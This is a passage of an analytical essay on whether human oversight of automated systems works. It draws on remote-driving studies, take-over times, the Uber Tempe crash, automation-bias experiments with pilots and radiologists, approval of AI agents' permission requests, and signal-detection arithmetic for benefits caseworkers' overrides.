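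Hans and Adamy (2025), in *Learning from Disengagements*, followed 25 remote drivers at Vay, a remote-driving company where Hans works, over 14,292 km of public roads in Las Vegas. A safety driver sat in each car and took over when the remote driver made a mistake, which happened 183 times, or about once every 78 km. Typical mistakes were braking too late for a sign, reacting too late to other road users and drifting out of the lane. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) adds harsh braking and trouble anticipating pedestrians and cyclists.

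The interventions became much rarer over each driver's first 400 km and then levelled off. Some of this improvement may be due to a change in the group of drivers, because only 16 of the 25 contributed data beyond 500 km. The conditions were also easy, with dry roads, daylight, a reliable connection and a speed limit of 35 mph (56 km/h).

The safety drivers in this study could act in time. They sat in the car and could take over by touching a pedal or the steering wheel. The remote driver also told them what she was about to do, so they knew something was wrong as soon as the car did something else. Hans and Adamy counted only the times a safety driver took over, so their figures don't show how often one should have but didn't.

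### Joining halfway through

Vay's remote drivers follow the car for the whole journey. An automated car needs a person much less often, so a company would rather have one operator cover many cars and connect to each only when it requests help. Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021), in *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators*, point out that the operator knows nothing about the scene when she connects. She has not seen, for example, a cyclist who passed a moment ago or a lorry that has been braking erratically.

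In field trials of semi-autonomous vehicles, the operator needed about 29 seconds to understand the situation if the vehicle could report what had gone wrong, for example that the ground was too rough for its planned route. If the vehicle could not report a reason, the operator needed 162 seconds on average. The second case is likely to be common in practice, because cars often request help when they meet something their software cannot identify.

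Either time is far too long for an emergency, so the car has to stop by itself, and the remote operator helps it get moving again. Stopping is usually safer than carrying on, but a car that stops in a line of traffic can be a danger to others. Mutzenich and colleagues describe British guidelines under which a remote operator should be as aware of the situation as a safety driver in the car, and respond as quickly. An operator who joins halfway through cannot meet that standard.

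### How long a driver needs

Wagner doubted that the driver of a partly automated car would be much use in an emergency, even though she is sitting in the car. He wrote that people typically need around 10 seconds for a basic return to manual control and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control. Both figures have a basis in research, but the studies measured something narrower than his wording suggests.

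The longer figure comes from *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014), a driving-simulator study in which the automation switched off either at regular intervals or after the driver had looked away from the road for a certain time. In both cases, drivers took 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily. The cars were travelling at 70 mph (113 km/h), according to Venturer's *Literature Review of Handover Issues*, written for a British driverless-car project. But a driver can brake long before her steering becomes steady, so this figure is a poor guide to whether she could avoid a collision.

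The 10-second figure is even less representative of an emergency. One of the works Wagner cites for it is *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017). As Mutzenich and colleagues describe the study, participants watched videos of a three-lane road and then reproduced the positions of the other cars. They needed 7 to 20 seconds of video to do this, and 20 seconds or more to judge how fast the other cars were going. The study did not time anyone taking the wheel. *Take over!*, a later study of the same kind, reports that a visually distracted driver needs about 7 seconds to regain situation awareness.

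Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 studies and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to take over. Drivers were slower when they had been looking at something else or holding a phone or tablet, and faster when the situation was urgent. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, the psychologists Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers to take over when nothing was wrong, sometimes while they were reading a newspaper. Their times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, according to EE World Online.

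The table converts these times into the distance a car covers at 100 km/h, or 27.8 metres per second.

| What the driver has done | Time | Distance at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Taken the controls, on average | 2.7 seconds | 75 metres |
| Understood the traffic around her after a distraction | 7 seconds | 194 metres |
| Regained basic control, according to Wagner | 10 seconds | 278 metres |
| Taken the controls, slowest of Eriksson and Stanton's drivers | 25.7 seconds | 714 metres |
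| Steered steadily | 35 to 40 seconds | 972 to 1,111 metres |

The gap between the first two rows is dangerous because a driver who takes the wheel after three seconds but understands the traffic only after seven can swerve into a car she has not noticed. Venturer's review describes an earlier experiment by Merat and Jamson in which drivers responded to the signal at once but braked less effectively than people who had been driving all along. A research review cited by Janssen and colleagues suggests that drivers with driving assistance are more likely to do other things at the wheel, so it is realistic to assume that the driver is distracted.

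A car that gives its driver 10 seconds' notice at 100 km/h has to detect the problem 278 metres ahead. This is feasible for a motorway exit or mapped roadworks, but rarely for a pedestrian. A car that brakes hard by itself, slowing by 7 metres per second every second, can stop from the same speed in about 55 metres.

### The crash in Tempe

The Uber crash in March 2018 involved both kinds of control a safety driver can have. The driver was supposed to watch the road throughout, and the car could also warn her. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the crash in its final report of November 2019. Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crosswalk.

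| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The car's radar detected her. The car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The software classified her in turn as a vehicle and as an unknown object |
| 2.6 | The software classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It classified her as an unknown object again and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It recognised that a collision was imminent and began a one-second pause |
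| 0.2 | The pause ended, a warning sounded and the car began to slow down |
| 0.02 | The safety driver took hold of the steering wheel |
| 0 | The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h) |

The safety driver braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

Whenever Uber's software changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. No one in the driver's seat could have seen this fault. Uber had also added a one-second pause to keep the car from braking hard at false alarms. It relied on the safety driver to act during the pause, but the car gave no warning that the pause had begun. When the warning sounded, the car was about four metres from Herzberg, too close for anyone to take over in time.

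The NTSB nevertheless concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. A driver who reacts in a second and a half and then brakes hard needs about 57 metres to stop from 44 mph, a distance the car would cover in just under three seconds at that speed. The radar had detected Herzberg well before then, but the safety driver did not look up until about a second before the car hit her.

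The safety driver in Tempe could physically have taken control in time, but only if already watching the road. The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It also blamed Uber for supervising its safety drivers poorly and failing to guard against their becoming complacent. Uber had stopped sending a second person in each car five months before the crash.

The Volvo's own automatic emergency braking might have done better than either the driver or Uber's software, but Uber kept it off while its software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to less than 10 mph (16 km/h) before impact in the other three.

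Another proposal is to collect human judgements beforehand. Mutzenich and colleagues describe systems that record how people would respond to thousands of simulated hazards, so that a car can look up a response instantly when it can't reliably identify what is ahead. Supporters claim that this could have prevented the Tempe crash. This is plausible because Uber's software kept reclassifying the pedestrian for about four seconds, but the car would still have needed an instruction to slow down when the classification was uncertain.

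### How many vehicles one person can supervise

If a car can stop safely and wait for help, a company can ask one person to look after several cars. Researchers in robotics, including Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, estimate how many with a measure called fan-out:

**fan-out = (time a vehicle can be left alone ÷ time the person needs per intervention) + 1**

Suppose a vehicle can run by itself for 60 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention. The fan-out, the number of vehicles one operator can handle, is 60 ÷ 20 + 1 = 4. While the first vehicle runs by itself, the operator has time to attend to three others before she has to return to it.

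Four vehicles is a maximum, because it leaves the operator no spare time, and if two vehicles need her at once, one has to wait. Each intervention also has to include the time she needs to understand the new scene. If that takes 29 seconds, as in the field trials with a known cause, each intervention lasts 49 seconds instead of 20 and the fan-out falls to 2.2. If it takes 162 seconds, the fan-out falls to 1.3, so she can look after only one vehicle.

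In a US Army demonstration that Chen and colleagues describe, one soldier could manage several unmanned ground vehicles when little was happening, but under attack each vehicle needed its own soldier.

Robotaxi companies report much higher numbers. Pony.ai, a Chinese operator, told investors in 2025 that it expected to have one remote assistant for every 30 vehicles by the end of that year. In February 2026 Waymo told the US senator Ed Markey that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or one for about every 43 cars.

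The companies have reached these figures by making cars that need help less often and by giving the assistants a smaller job; people have not become ten times better at supervising. By the formula, if each intervention takes 20 seconds, one person can look after 43 cars only if each can run by itself for at least 14 minutes, or 34 minutes if each intervention takes 49 seconds. Waymo's assistants answer the car's questions, such as whether a lane is closed, while the car controls its own steering and brakes. The companies' figures are hard to check, and Waymo's 3,000 cars are not all on the road at once.

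Cruise, an American company that has since closed its robotaxi business, gave a more useful figure in 2023, when it said its cars received remote assistance 2 to 4 percent of the time. That implies a fan-out of 50 at 2 percent and 25 at 4 percent.

The formula also assumes that cars need help at different times. On 20 December 2025 a power cut disabled traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but some first sent requests for a human assistant to confirm this. So many requests arrived at once that the answers came late, and cars stood still in the road. The fan-out on an ordinary day was a poor guide to how many assistants Waymo would need during the power cut.

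### Performance when the automation fails

A person who rarely has to intervene may also do it badly. In 2019, according to Mutzenich and colleagues, people took over from Waymo's test cars in California once every 13,182 miles. At an average of 30 mph, that is about once every 440 hours, or eleven working weeks.

Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human performance consequences of stages and levels of automation*, combined the results of 18 experiments on how the amount of automation affects people. Participants had different amounts of automated help with tasks such as monitoring a simulated process, and in some experiments the researchers made the help fail. With more automation, people did better while it worked, and their workload fell. But they were less aware of the situation, and they did worse when the automation failed and they had to do the task themselves.

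The losses were greatest once the automation went beyond analysing information to choosing actions. In the benefits office, this would mean recommending that a payment be stopped instead of only giving a risk score. An office worried about the software failing would therefore do better to have it present the facts and leave the choice to the caseworker, although the office would lose some of the benefit that recommendations bring when the software works.

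These were mostly laboratory experiments, and only some of them included a failure. Experienced staff may cope better than volunteers who had just learned a task, and the simulator research that Jamieson and Skraaning drew on gives some reason to doubt that the pattern holds for experienced staff. The finding applies most clearly to people with little practice, including most car drivers.

### Losing the skill itself

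Bainbridge feared that operators would lose skills they no longer used. A study of Polish doctors gives this fear some support in work that doesn't require action within seconds (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*). Four centres had introduced AI that points out possible growths during colonoscopies, which are camera examinations of the bowel. The main measure was the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

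After the AI was introduced, doctors used it for some colonoscopies but not others. The study compared the colonoscopies done without it with those from the three months before its introduction. The share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4 percent to 22.4 percent. At the earlier rate, they might have found an adenoma in about one more patient in every 17. The doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

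The study was not a randomised trial of AI's effect on skill, so something other than the AI may have caused the decline. The centres did 795 examinations in the three months before the AI arrived and 1,382 in the three months after, so the doctors may have been more rushed or tired. The patients may also have been different. If the doctors had simply come to depend on the AI, one would expect them to do at least as well with it as they used to do alone, but they found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of the examinations with AI, which is also lower than before. The result is a good reason to test for lost skill, but it does not establish how much of the decline the AI caused.

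Hardin and colleagues interviewed remote drivers, who said that they had to drive every day to keep their skill, even as experts. Someone who takes over a car once every eleven weeks gets far less practice.

### How much of this applies to an office

A benefits claim can usually wait for a person to review it, whereas a car may travel 28 metres every second. The office can also decide what happens in the meantime. If the claimant keeps his money until someone has reviewed the flag, waiting serves the same purpose as a safe stop in a car. It works better, because a stopped car may block a road. Drivers' take-over times are therefore poor evidence about caseworkers, and they don't show that office oversight is hopeless.

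Some office decisions have a physical deadline. A bank has to approve or refuse a card payment while the customer stands at the till, so software decides and a person can only correct the decision afterwards. A council that allocates emergency housing may have until the evening to decide.

The findings about understanding a situation apply more directly to offices. A caseworker who opens a flagged claim, like a remote operator who joins halfway through, has not followed the case and has to work out what happened. In the field trials, vehicles that could report why they had stopped saved their operators more than two minutes each time. A flag reading "no income reported for June, 12,000 euros for the year" may save a caseworker a similar amount of searching compared with a bare score. It also directs her attention to June, which is unhelpful if the mistake is elsewhere in the file.

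Office workers can lose skills too. The colonoscopy study is closer to a caseworker's job than any of the driving experiments, because doctors also look for something that is usually absent and have minutes to look. The study can't show how much skill caseworkers lose, but having plenty of time for each case did not obviously protect the doctors.

In an office, managers set the main limit on time. Wagner quotes Frontex, the EU's border agency, as saying that a border guard has 12 seconds on average to decide whether a traveller is legitimate. The figure, which he took from a 2014 publication, describes ordinary checks, not reviews of software. He thinks guards are unlikely to get much longer to assess an automated system's results. If they don't, they will have about as long to question a computer's warning about a traveller as a distracted driver needs to understand the traffic around her.

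The two cases look alike but have different causes. The guard has only 12 seconds because of how many travellers and guards there are and how long a queue the authorities will accept. *Human involvement in autonomous decision-making systems* gives a similar example from Amazon, whose recruiting software rated applicants from one to five and consistently marked women down. Recruiters had little say over whom to interview because they had so many applicants and so little time to decide.

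Employers can change such time limits. To give every traveller a minute instead of 12 seconds, a border post would need five times as many guards at the desks, or the queue would move at a fifth of the speed. Giving more time only to doubtful cases would require fewer guards or cause less delay. EU border rules already let a guard send a traveller to a second check away from the queue, where a colleague can take as long as the case needs. That helps a traveller whom the computer has wrongly flagged, provided that the colleague is free to disagree with the computer.

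## Can a person tell when the system is wrong?

A border guard at the second check may have all the time he needs, but he can only help a wrongly flagged traveller if he notices the computer's mistake. Since airlines began to computerise their cockpits, psychologists have studied how often people notice such mistakes. People miss them for at least three reasons, and a measure that deals with one may do nothing about the others.

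### Vigilance, complacency and automation bias

The longer someone watches for a rare event, the more likely they are to miss it. Mackworth measured this decline in vigilance in 1950. It comes from the length and dullness of the task, and it affects people watching a plain dial as well as people watching a computer.

People become complacent when a system has a good record. A caseworker who has checked 200 flags and found them all correct starts to check later ones less often or less closely, to make time for other work. She may be fully alert, and her choice may even be reasonable, because checking takes time and has found no mistakes. But it makes her more likely to miss a mistake when one occurs.

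Automation bias can affect people even when they look at the evidence. A caseworker might open a file, see that the claimant's job ended in May, and approve the flag anyway because the software gave it a high score. Experiments suggest that people may skip some of the other evidence, give it too little weight, or look at it without taking it in.

Researchers divide the resulting mistakes into errors of omission and commission. A caseworker makes an error of omission when she overlooks a problem because the software did not flag it. She makes an error of commission when she follows a wrong recommendation without checking it or despite evidence against it. Poor vigilance and complacency can also cause omissions, so a missed problem alone is not enough to establish the cause.

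### Students and pilots in the simulator

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing the same task with and without a computer's help. Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, watched four gauges, and pressed a button whenever they passed a marked point on a map.

Half of the students also had a computer aid that announced when to press a button. The researchers told them that the gauges and the map were always right but that the aid could be wrong. Over 100 events, the aid failed to give an instruction six times when it should have and gave a wrong one six times. The table shows the average results per student from *Automation*, Skitka's paper for NASA.

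| | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed, of the 6 the aid failed to announce | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.9 | None given |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students using the aid missed 41 percent of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3 percent of the same events for students without it. Both groups spent the same amount of time at the same screen, so tiredness or boredom alone cannot explain the difference. The comparison does not separate complacency from automation bias, because a student who had stopped looking at the gauges and one who took the lack of an alert to mean nothing was wrong would both have missed the event.

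The wrong instructions are clearer evidence of automation bias. Students followed 65 percent of them, although the gauges or the map would have shown that the instructions were wrong. Only one student followed none. On average, the students guessed that the aid announced events correctly about 81 percent of the time, so knowing that a machine makes mistakes evidently does not ensure that people check it. The true figure was 94 percent.

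Professional pilots made mistakes similar to those of students, who have little at stake in a simulator. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit display falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators would show a real fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine anyway. Afterwards they said on a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

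Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots tended to "remember" seeing signs they had expected but that were not there. An organisation therefore learns little by asking its overseers whether they checked the evidence, because they may honestly misremember. Pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more often and made fewer errors. The researchers tried to create that feeling by making some pilots more accountable than others, but this did not significantly change their performance.

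### Doctors reading images

Doctors who examine images have more time than pilots, and the evidence stays in front of them. In a 2023 experiment described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate them on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

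| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The drop is very large, and even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. But good suggestions may have raised the figures in the left column, in which case the gap between the columns overstates the harm done by bad suggestions. The radiologists were also using a simulated product in a test, with no real patients waiting for the result.

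In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller effect with a working AI system. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in 20 tissue images were tumour cells. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task on the same images with the AI's estimates on the screen. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 percent, the minimum for a common method of DNA sequencing.

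Experts made 560 estimates with the AI. In 38 cases, about 7 percent, an expert changed a correct estimate to a wrong one after the AI gave a wrong estimate. In another 29 cases, the AI's correct estimate led an expert to correct a mistake. On average, the experts' estimates were closer to the truth with the AI than without it.

The 7 percent is not directly comparable with the mammography results, because it is a share of all the estimates, including the many for which the AI was right or the expert had already been wrong. The share must have been higher among the cases in which the expert was right at first and the AI was wrong, but Rosbach and colleagues do not report it.

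Half of the estimates had a ten-second limit. Experts abandoned correct answers no more often under the limit, but when they did, their estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points, compared with 19 without the limit. This difference is suggestive at best, because there were only 19 such cases in each condition.

### Which errors people can see

The mammography and pathology experiments show how often people follow bad advice, but they give less evidence about which mistakes people can recognise. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people in the United States each looked at ten tables from company reports and judged whether an AI had read the right greenhouse gas figure from each one. The researchers had written the "AI" answers themselves so they could choose the mistakes.

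| Mistake in the suggested answer | How often people caught it |
|---|---|
| Misspelled figure, such as two confused digits | 82% |
| Correct figure from the wrong year or category | About 77% |
| Figure that broke the rules for what to count | 31% |

Every screen showed the rules at the bottom. People could catch a wrong digit by comparing two numbers, but to catch a breach of the rules they had to understand why a number that was in the table was still the wrong one. They spent about as long on wrong suggestions (54 seconds on average) as on correct ones (55 seconds).

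In a benefits office, a caseworker can easily catch a typing error in a claimant's income if the tax record is on the same screen. It is harder to notice that the software has counted a tax refund as earnings, because the claimant did receive the money and the caseworker has to know that the rules exclude it. If the claimant's dismissal letter never reached the office, the caseworker can't find the mistake by reading the file, however carefully.

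Gaube and colleagues similarly say that detecting errors depends both on whether the errors are detectable and on whether the overseer is able to identify them. An organisation that responds to every missed error by telling staff to concentrate will therefore do nothing about the errors that nobody could have seen.

Beck and colleagues also tested what might affect how closely people check suggestions. Giving half of the participants a chance to win a small bonus for accuracy made no difference. Nor did it matter whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong. This is some evidence that a good first impression isn't enough to make people complacent, although three suggestions may be too few to create one. When people had to type in the right figure each time they rejected a suggestion, they rejected fewer wrong suggestions but also fewer correct ones, and accuracy barely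 changed.

People's attitudes mattered more. Among participants surveyed beforehand, those sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct answers. Managers who choose an enthusiast to oversee a new system may therefore be choosing someone less likely to notice its mistakes.

### When people reject good advice

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks like their own work. Other studies of that kind found much weaker evidence of the bias than studies of paid online volunteers did. The survey suggests that these volunteers have no reason to check the advice because they earn more by working quickly.

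This is a fair criticism of many experiments, but it can't explain all of the results, because the pilots and radiologists were experts doing familiar tasks. Experience did help the radiologists, and the more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI, so expertise probably reduces automation bias without removing it.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) suggests that some groups resist wrong advice better than others. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 university-educated people of a similar age from nine countries. Each person had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the nine-country group followed the advice and switched to a wrong answer in 9.0 percent of trials,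 compared with 3.9 percent for the cadets.

As in the pathology study, these shares include trials in which the advice was right. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at trials with wrong advice, and allowed for differences such as age and practice scores, they estimated that 18 percent of the public and 8 percent of the cadets would follow it. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had been extensively tested as when it was still in testing, but the adviser's testing status made almost no difference to the public.

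The cadets' training may partly explain this, as the authors suggest, but the experiment did not vary training. The public sample also dates from 2022 and the cadet sample from 2025, when people had more experience with AI. In practice rounds, the cadets identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly. The public identified only 52 percent, barely better than chance, so they had good reason to take advice.

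Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, which would make distrust a much bigger problem than blind trust. This figure is probably too high. The analysis includes about as many trials as there were easier rounds with AI advice, so it seems to count rounds in which the advice matched the person's first answer. Someone who was right from the start and kept their answer would then count as having rejected the advice.

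People do reject correct advice, sometimes with terrible results. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, one of the suggested figures was right for a technical reason that few people knew, and only 21 percent accepted it. Overseers who know too little to recognise a wrong answer will often fail to recognise a right one too.

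People can also trust a system selectively. The public administration researchers Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2022. People did not follow an algorithm's prediction more readily than a human expert's in any of the three. In the second experiment, with 904 members of the public, people were more likely to follow a prediction if it matched a stereotype about the group of the person being assessed, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. The researchers call this selective adherence.

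This pattern is worrying for oversight because an overseer who behaves this way will let through the errors that harm people she already suspects. It did not appear in the third experiment, which tested 1,345 civil servants shortly after the childcare benefits scandal. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, this alertness may fade as people forget the scandal. The result also shows that officials don't inevitably follow their prejudices when they use an algorithm.

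### Why rare errors are the hardest to catch

Nearly all of these experiments contained far more errors than an office or a hospital would accept from a working system. The aid in the flight simulator was wrong or silent in 12 of 100 events, and the mammography suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, four suggestions were wrong in the last seven tables each person saw. Researchers need many errors to get a usable result from a short session, but people who see frequent errors have more reason to stay alert.

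*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) examined how a high share of cancers affects radiologists. Half of the women whose mammograms they read had cancer, compared with fewer than one in a hundred in ordinary screening.

Rare errors are hard to catch partly because people become complacent when a system has a good record. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more errors from complacency when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

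The rarity of errors would be a problem even for an overseer who never lost concentration. Suppose a caseworker suspects 80 percent of the wrong flags and 5 percent of the correct ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 flags.

| | 200 flags are wrong | 20 flags are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags she suspects | 160 | 16 |
| Correct flags she suspects | 40 | 49 |
| Share of her suspicions that are justified | 80% | 25% |

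She is equally good at her job in both columns. With the better software, though, three out of four of her suspicions turn out to be unfounded. She may sensibly conclude that the software is usually right even when she doubts it, and begin to ignore her doubts. She also has only 20 wrong flags to learn from, and she will never find out about many of them.

The system's skill at other tasks can also mislead an overseer. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the abilities of leading AI systems as "jagged" because they do well on some difficult tasks and fail on simpler ones, such as counting the objects in a picture. We usually expect a colleague who can do the hard part of a job to manage the easy part. An overseer who assumes the same of an AI system will look for errors in the wrong places.

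### Approving an agent's requests

Harmful actions are also rare among those that AI agents ask permission to take. An agent is a program that carries out a task in many steps, for example by editing files and running commands on a programmer's computer. Many agents ask the programmer for permission before a step that could do damage.

We can learn little from an approval rate alone about whether people catch a system's harmful requests, and the same is true of a caseworker's override rate. Suppose a programmer receives 1,000 requests, ten of which would do damage, and approves 950. Her approval rate is 95 percent whether her 50 refusals include all ten harmful requests or none of them.

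A programmer's approval rate limits how many harmful requests she can have caught. If 80 requests were harmful and she refused only 50 in total, she approved at least 30 harmful ones. A rate of 100 percent means that asking her permission has never changed what the agent did, although this may be fine if the agent has never asked to do anything harmful. The rate is less useful for comparing people, because it depends on what the agent asks. If a programmer lets the agent read files without asking, many harmless requests are no longer counted, so her approval rate may fall even though she is no more careful.

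Approving is also easier than refusing, because one click lets the agent continue, while a person who refuses usually has to work out what it should do instead. Participants in Beck and colleagues' experiment rejected fewer suggestions when a rejection meant extra work, and a programmer who is busy with something else may well do the same.

A person may not have the information she needs to tell when the system is wrong. A request to delete a folder called "old" looks harmless, but the folder might hold the only copy of last year's accounts. The command doesn't show what the folder contains, so she would have to open it.

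Better evidence would come from mixing in test requests that a careful reader would refuse and counting how many the programmer approves. The time she takes is also useful. If she approves a forty-line command in one second, she has not read it. But a long pause is only weak evidence that she has, because she may have been doing something else.

### When detection is feasible

People are most likely to catch an error when checking an output takes less effort than producing it. Comparing a number with the table it came from takes seconds, and people in Beck and colleagues' experiment caught most of the wrong digits. Rosbach and colleagues note that counting tumour cells by hand is more accurate than estimating by eye, but too slow for routine use. A pathologist can therefore check any one of the AI's estimates by counting, but doesn't have time to check them all.

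Many outputs are predictions, which nobody can check when they are made. A judge can correct a mistake in a defendant's record, but she can't look up whether he will be arrested again in the next two years. She can only assess whether the prediction seems reasonable. Bainbridge made a similar point about process operators.

The overseer also needs information from outside the system, and she has to look at it. The students could have found the errors by checking their gauges, and the pilots by checking five other signs of fire, but most of them didn't. People are more likely to look if checking is a required part of the job. A caseworker who phones every claimant before stopping a payment will hear about the dismissal even if she has no doubts about the flag.

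Finally, a caseworker needs to find out soon and often whether she was right. A driver sees at once if she has turned too far, but a caseworker who approves a wrong fraud flag hears of it only if the claimant objects, which few people did in the Dutch childcare scandal. If she clears a fraudulent claim, she may never find out. The office can supply some of this feedback by thoroughly investigating a random sample of the claims she decided, including some the software never flagged, and telling her the results within days.

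The benefits office could meet all of these conditions for a flag that reports a mismatch between the income a claimant declared for June and his tax record. The caseworker can compare the two figures, ask the claimant when his job ended, and learn from the reply whether the flag was right. If the software instead gives him a 70 percent chance of committing fraud next year, she has nothing to compare the number with. Even if he commits no fraud, that won't show the number was wrong, because about 30 percent of people with a well-calibrated score of 70 percent won't either.

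## Do human corrections improve the results?

Like Gaube and colleagues, the EDPS judges oversight by its effect on outcomes. An overseer who catches most of a system's errors can still fail to improve outcomes if she also rejects too many correct decisions.

### Hits and false alarms

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats the overseer as a detector of the system's errors. Her *hit rate* is the share of errors she overrides, and her *false-alarm rate* is the share of correct decisions she overrides.

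Suppose the benefits software makes 10,000 decisions in a year, each to stop a payment or continue it, and 200 of them are wrong. A caseworker reviews all 10,000. She corrects 60 percent of the errors but also reverses 5 percent of the 9,800 correct decisions. She therefore fixes 120 errors and introduces 490 new ones, so the total rises from 200 to 570.

Neither of her rates looks bad. The trouble is that correct decisions outnumber errors by 49 to one, so a small share of them is a bigger number than a large share of the errors. If all errors cost the same, she improves the results only when:

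**false-alarm rate < hit rate × (errors ÷ correct decisions)**

The limit here is 0.6 × 200 ÷ 9,800, or about 1.2 percent, so she would have to leave alone nearly 99 of every 100 correct decisions.

Altogether she overrides 610 decisions, or 6.1 percent. Someone who reversed 610 decisions at random would have the same override rate but catch only about 12 errors. A manager who looked only at override rates could not tell her from the person choosing at random.

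The manager can learn more by checking whether the overrides were right. Each correct override removes one error and each mistaken one adds one, so the caseworker reduces errors only if more than half of her overrides are correct. In the example, only 120 of 610 were correct. The office could estimate this share by thoroughly investigating a random sample of her overrides. It would then learn whether the software would have done better without her, though not how many errors she missed.

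She could also do less harm by being more cautious. Signal detection theory, the mathematics behind this model, separates a detector's *sensitivity* (its ability to tell targets from noise) from its *response bias* (its readiness to report a target). *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) applies both terms to people and machines. Under the theory's usual assumptions, a caseworker with the same sensitivity would do best by overriding only the 40 or so decisions she was nearly sure were wrong.

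| | The caseworker | Someone overriding at random | The same caseworker, overriding only when nearly sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions overridden | 610 | 610 | 40 |
| Errors removed | 120 | 12 | 27 |
| Errors added | 490 | 598 | 13 |
| Errors left, from 200 | 570 | 786 | 186 |

When she is cautious, her corrections prevent more errors than they cause, but the net reduction is only 14 errors. If she spent twenty minutes on each of the 10,000 decisions, her reviews would cost the office about two full-time salaries.

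### When some errors are worse than others

The calculation changes if one kind of error does more harm than the other. Suppose all of the caseworker's overrides restore payments that the software had stopped. Then 120 honest claimants keep their money because of her, and 490 fraudulent claims get paid. She improves the results if wrongly stopping a payment is more than about four times as bad as wrongly making one (490 ÷ 120). Many people would say it is, because an honest claimant whose payment is stopped may lose his home.

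If all her overrides instead stopped payments that the software had approved, she would prevent 120 frauds but withhold money from 490 honest people. Her rates would be the same, but almost nobody would want her to continue.

In some jobs, a missed detection is so much worse than a false alarm that a large number of false alarms is acceptable. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) points out that a train that brakes for something other than a person might lose only time. If it fails to brake for a person, somebody may die.

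How much weight to give each kind of error is a value judgement that someone has to make. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a scoring tool that American courts use when deciding whom to release before trial. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai and Jiang, 2020) analysed early data from a trial of the PSA and found that its recommendations might be unnecessarily severe unless a new crime is considered harmful enough. Whether a judge who overrides the tool to release a defendant is correcting an error or making one may therefore depend on how harmful a new crime is considered to be. If nobody sets the weights before looking at the results, almost any pattern of overrides can be defended.

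### People with AI, people alone and AI alone

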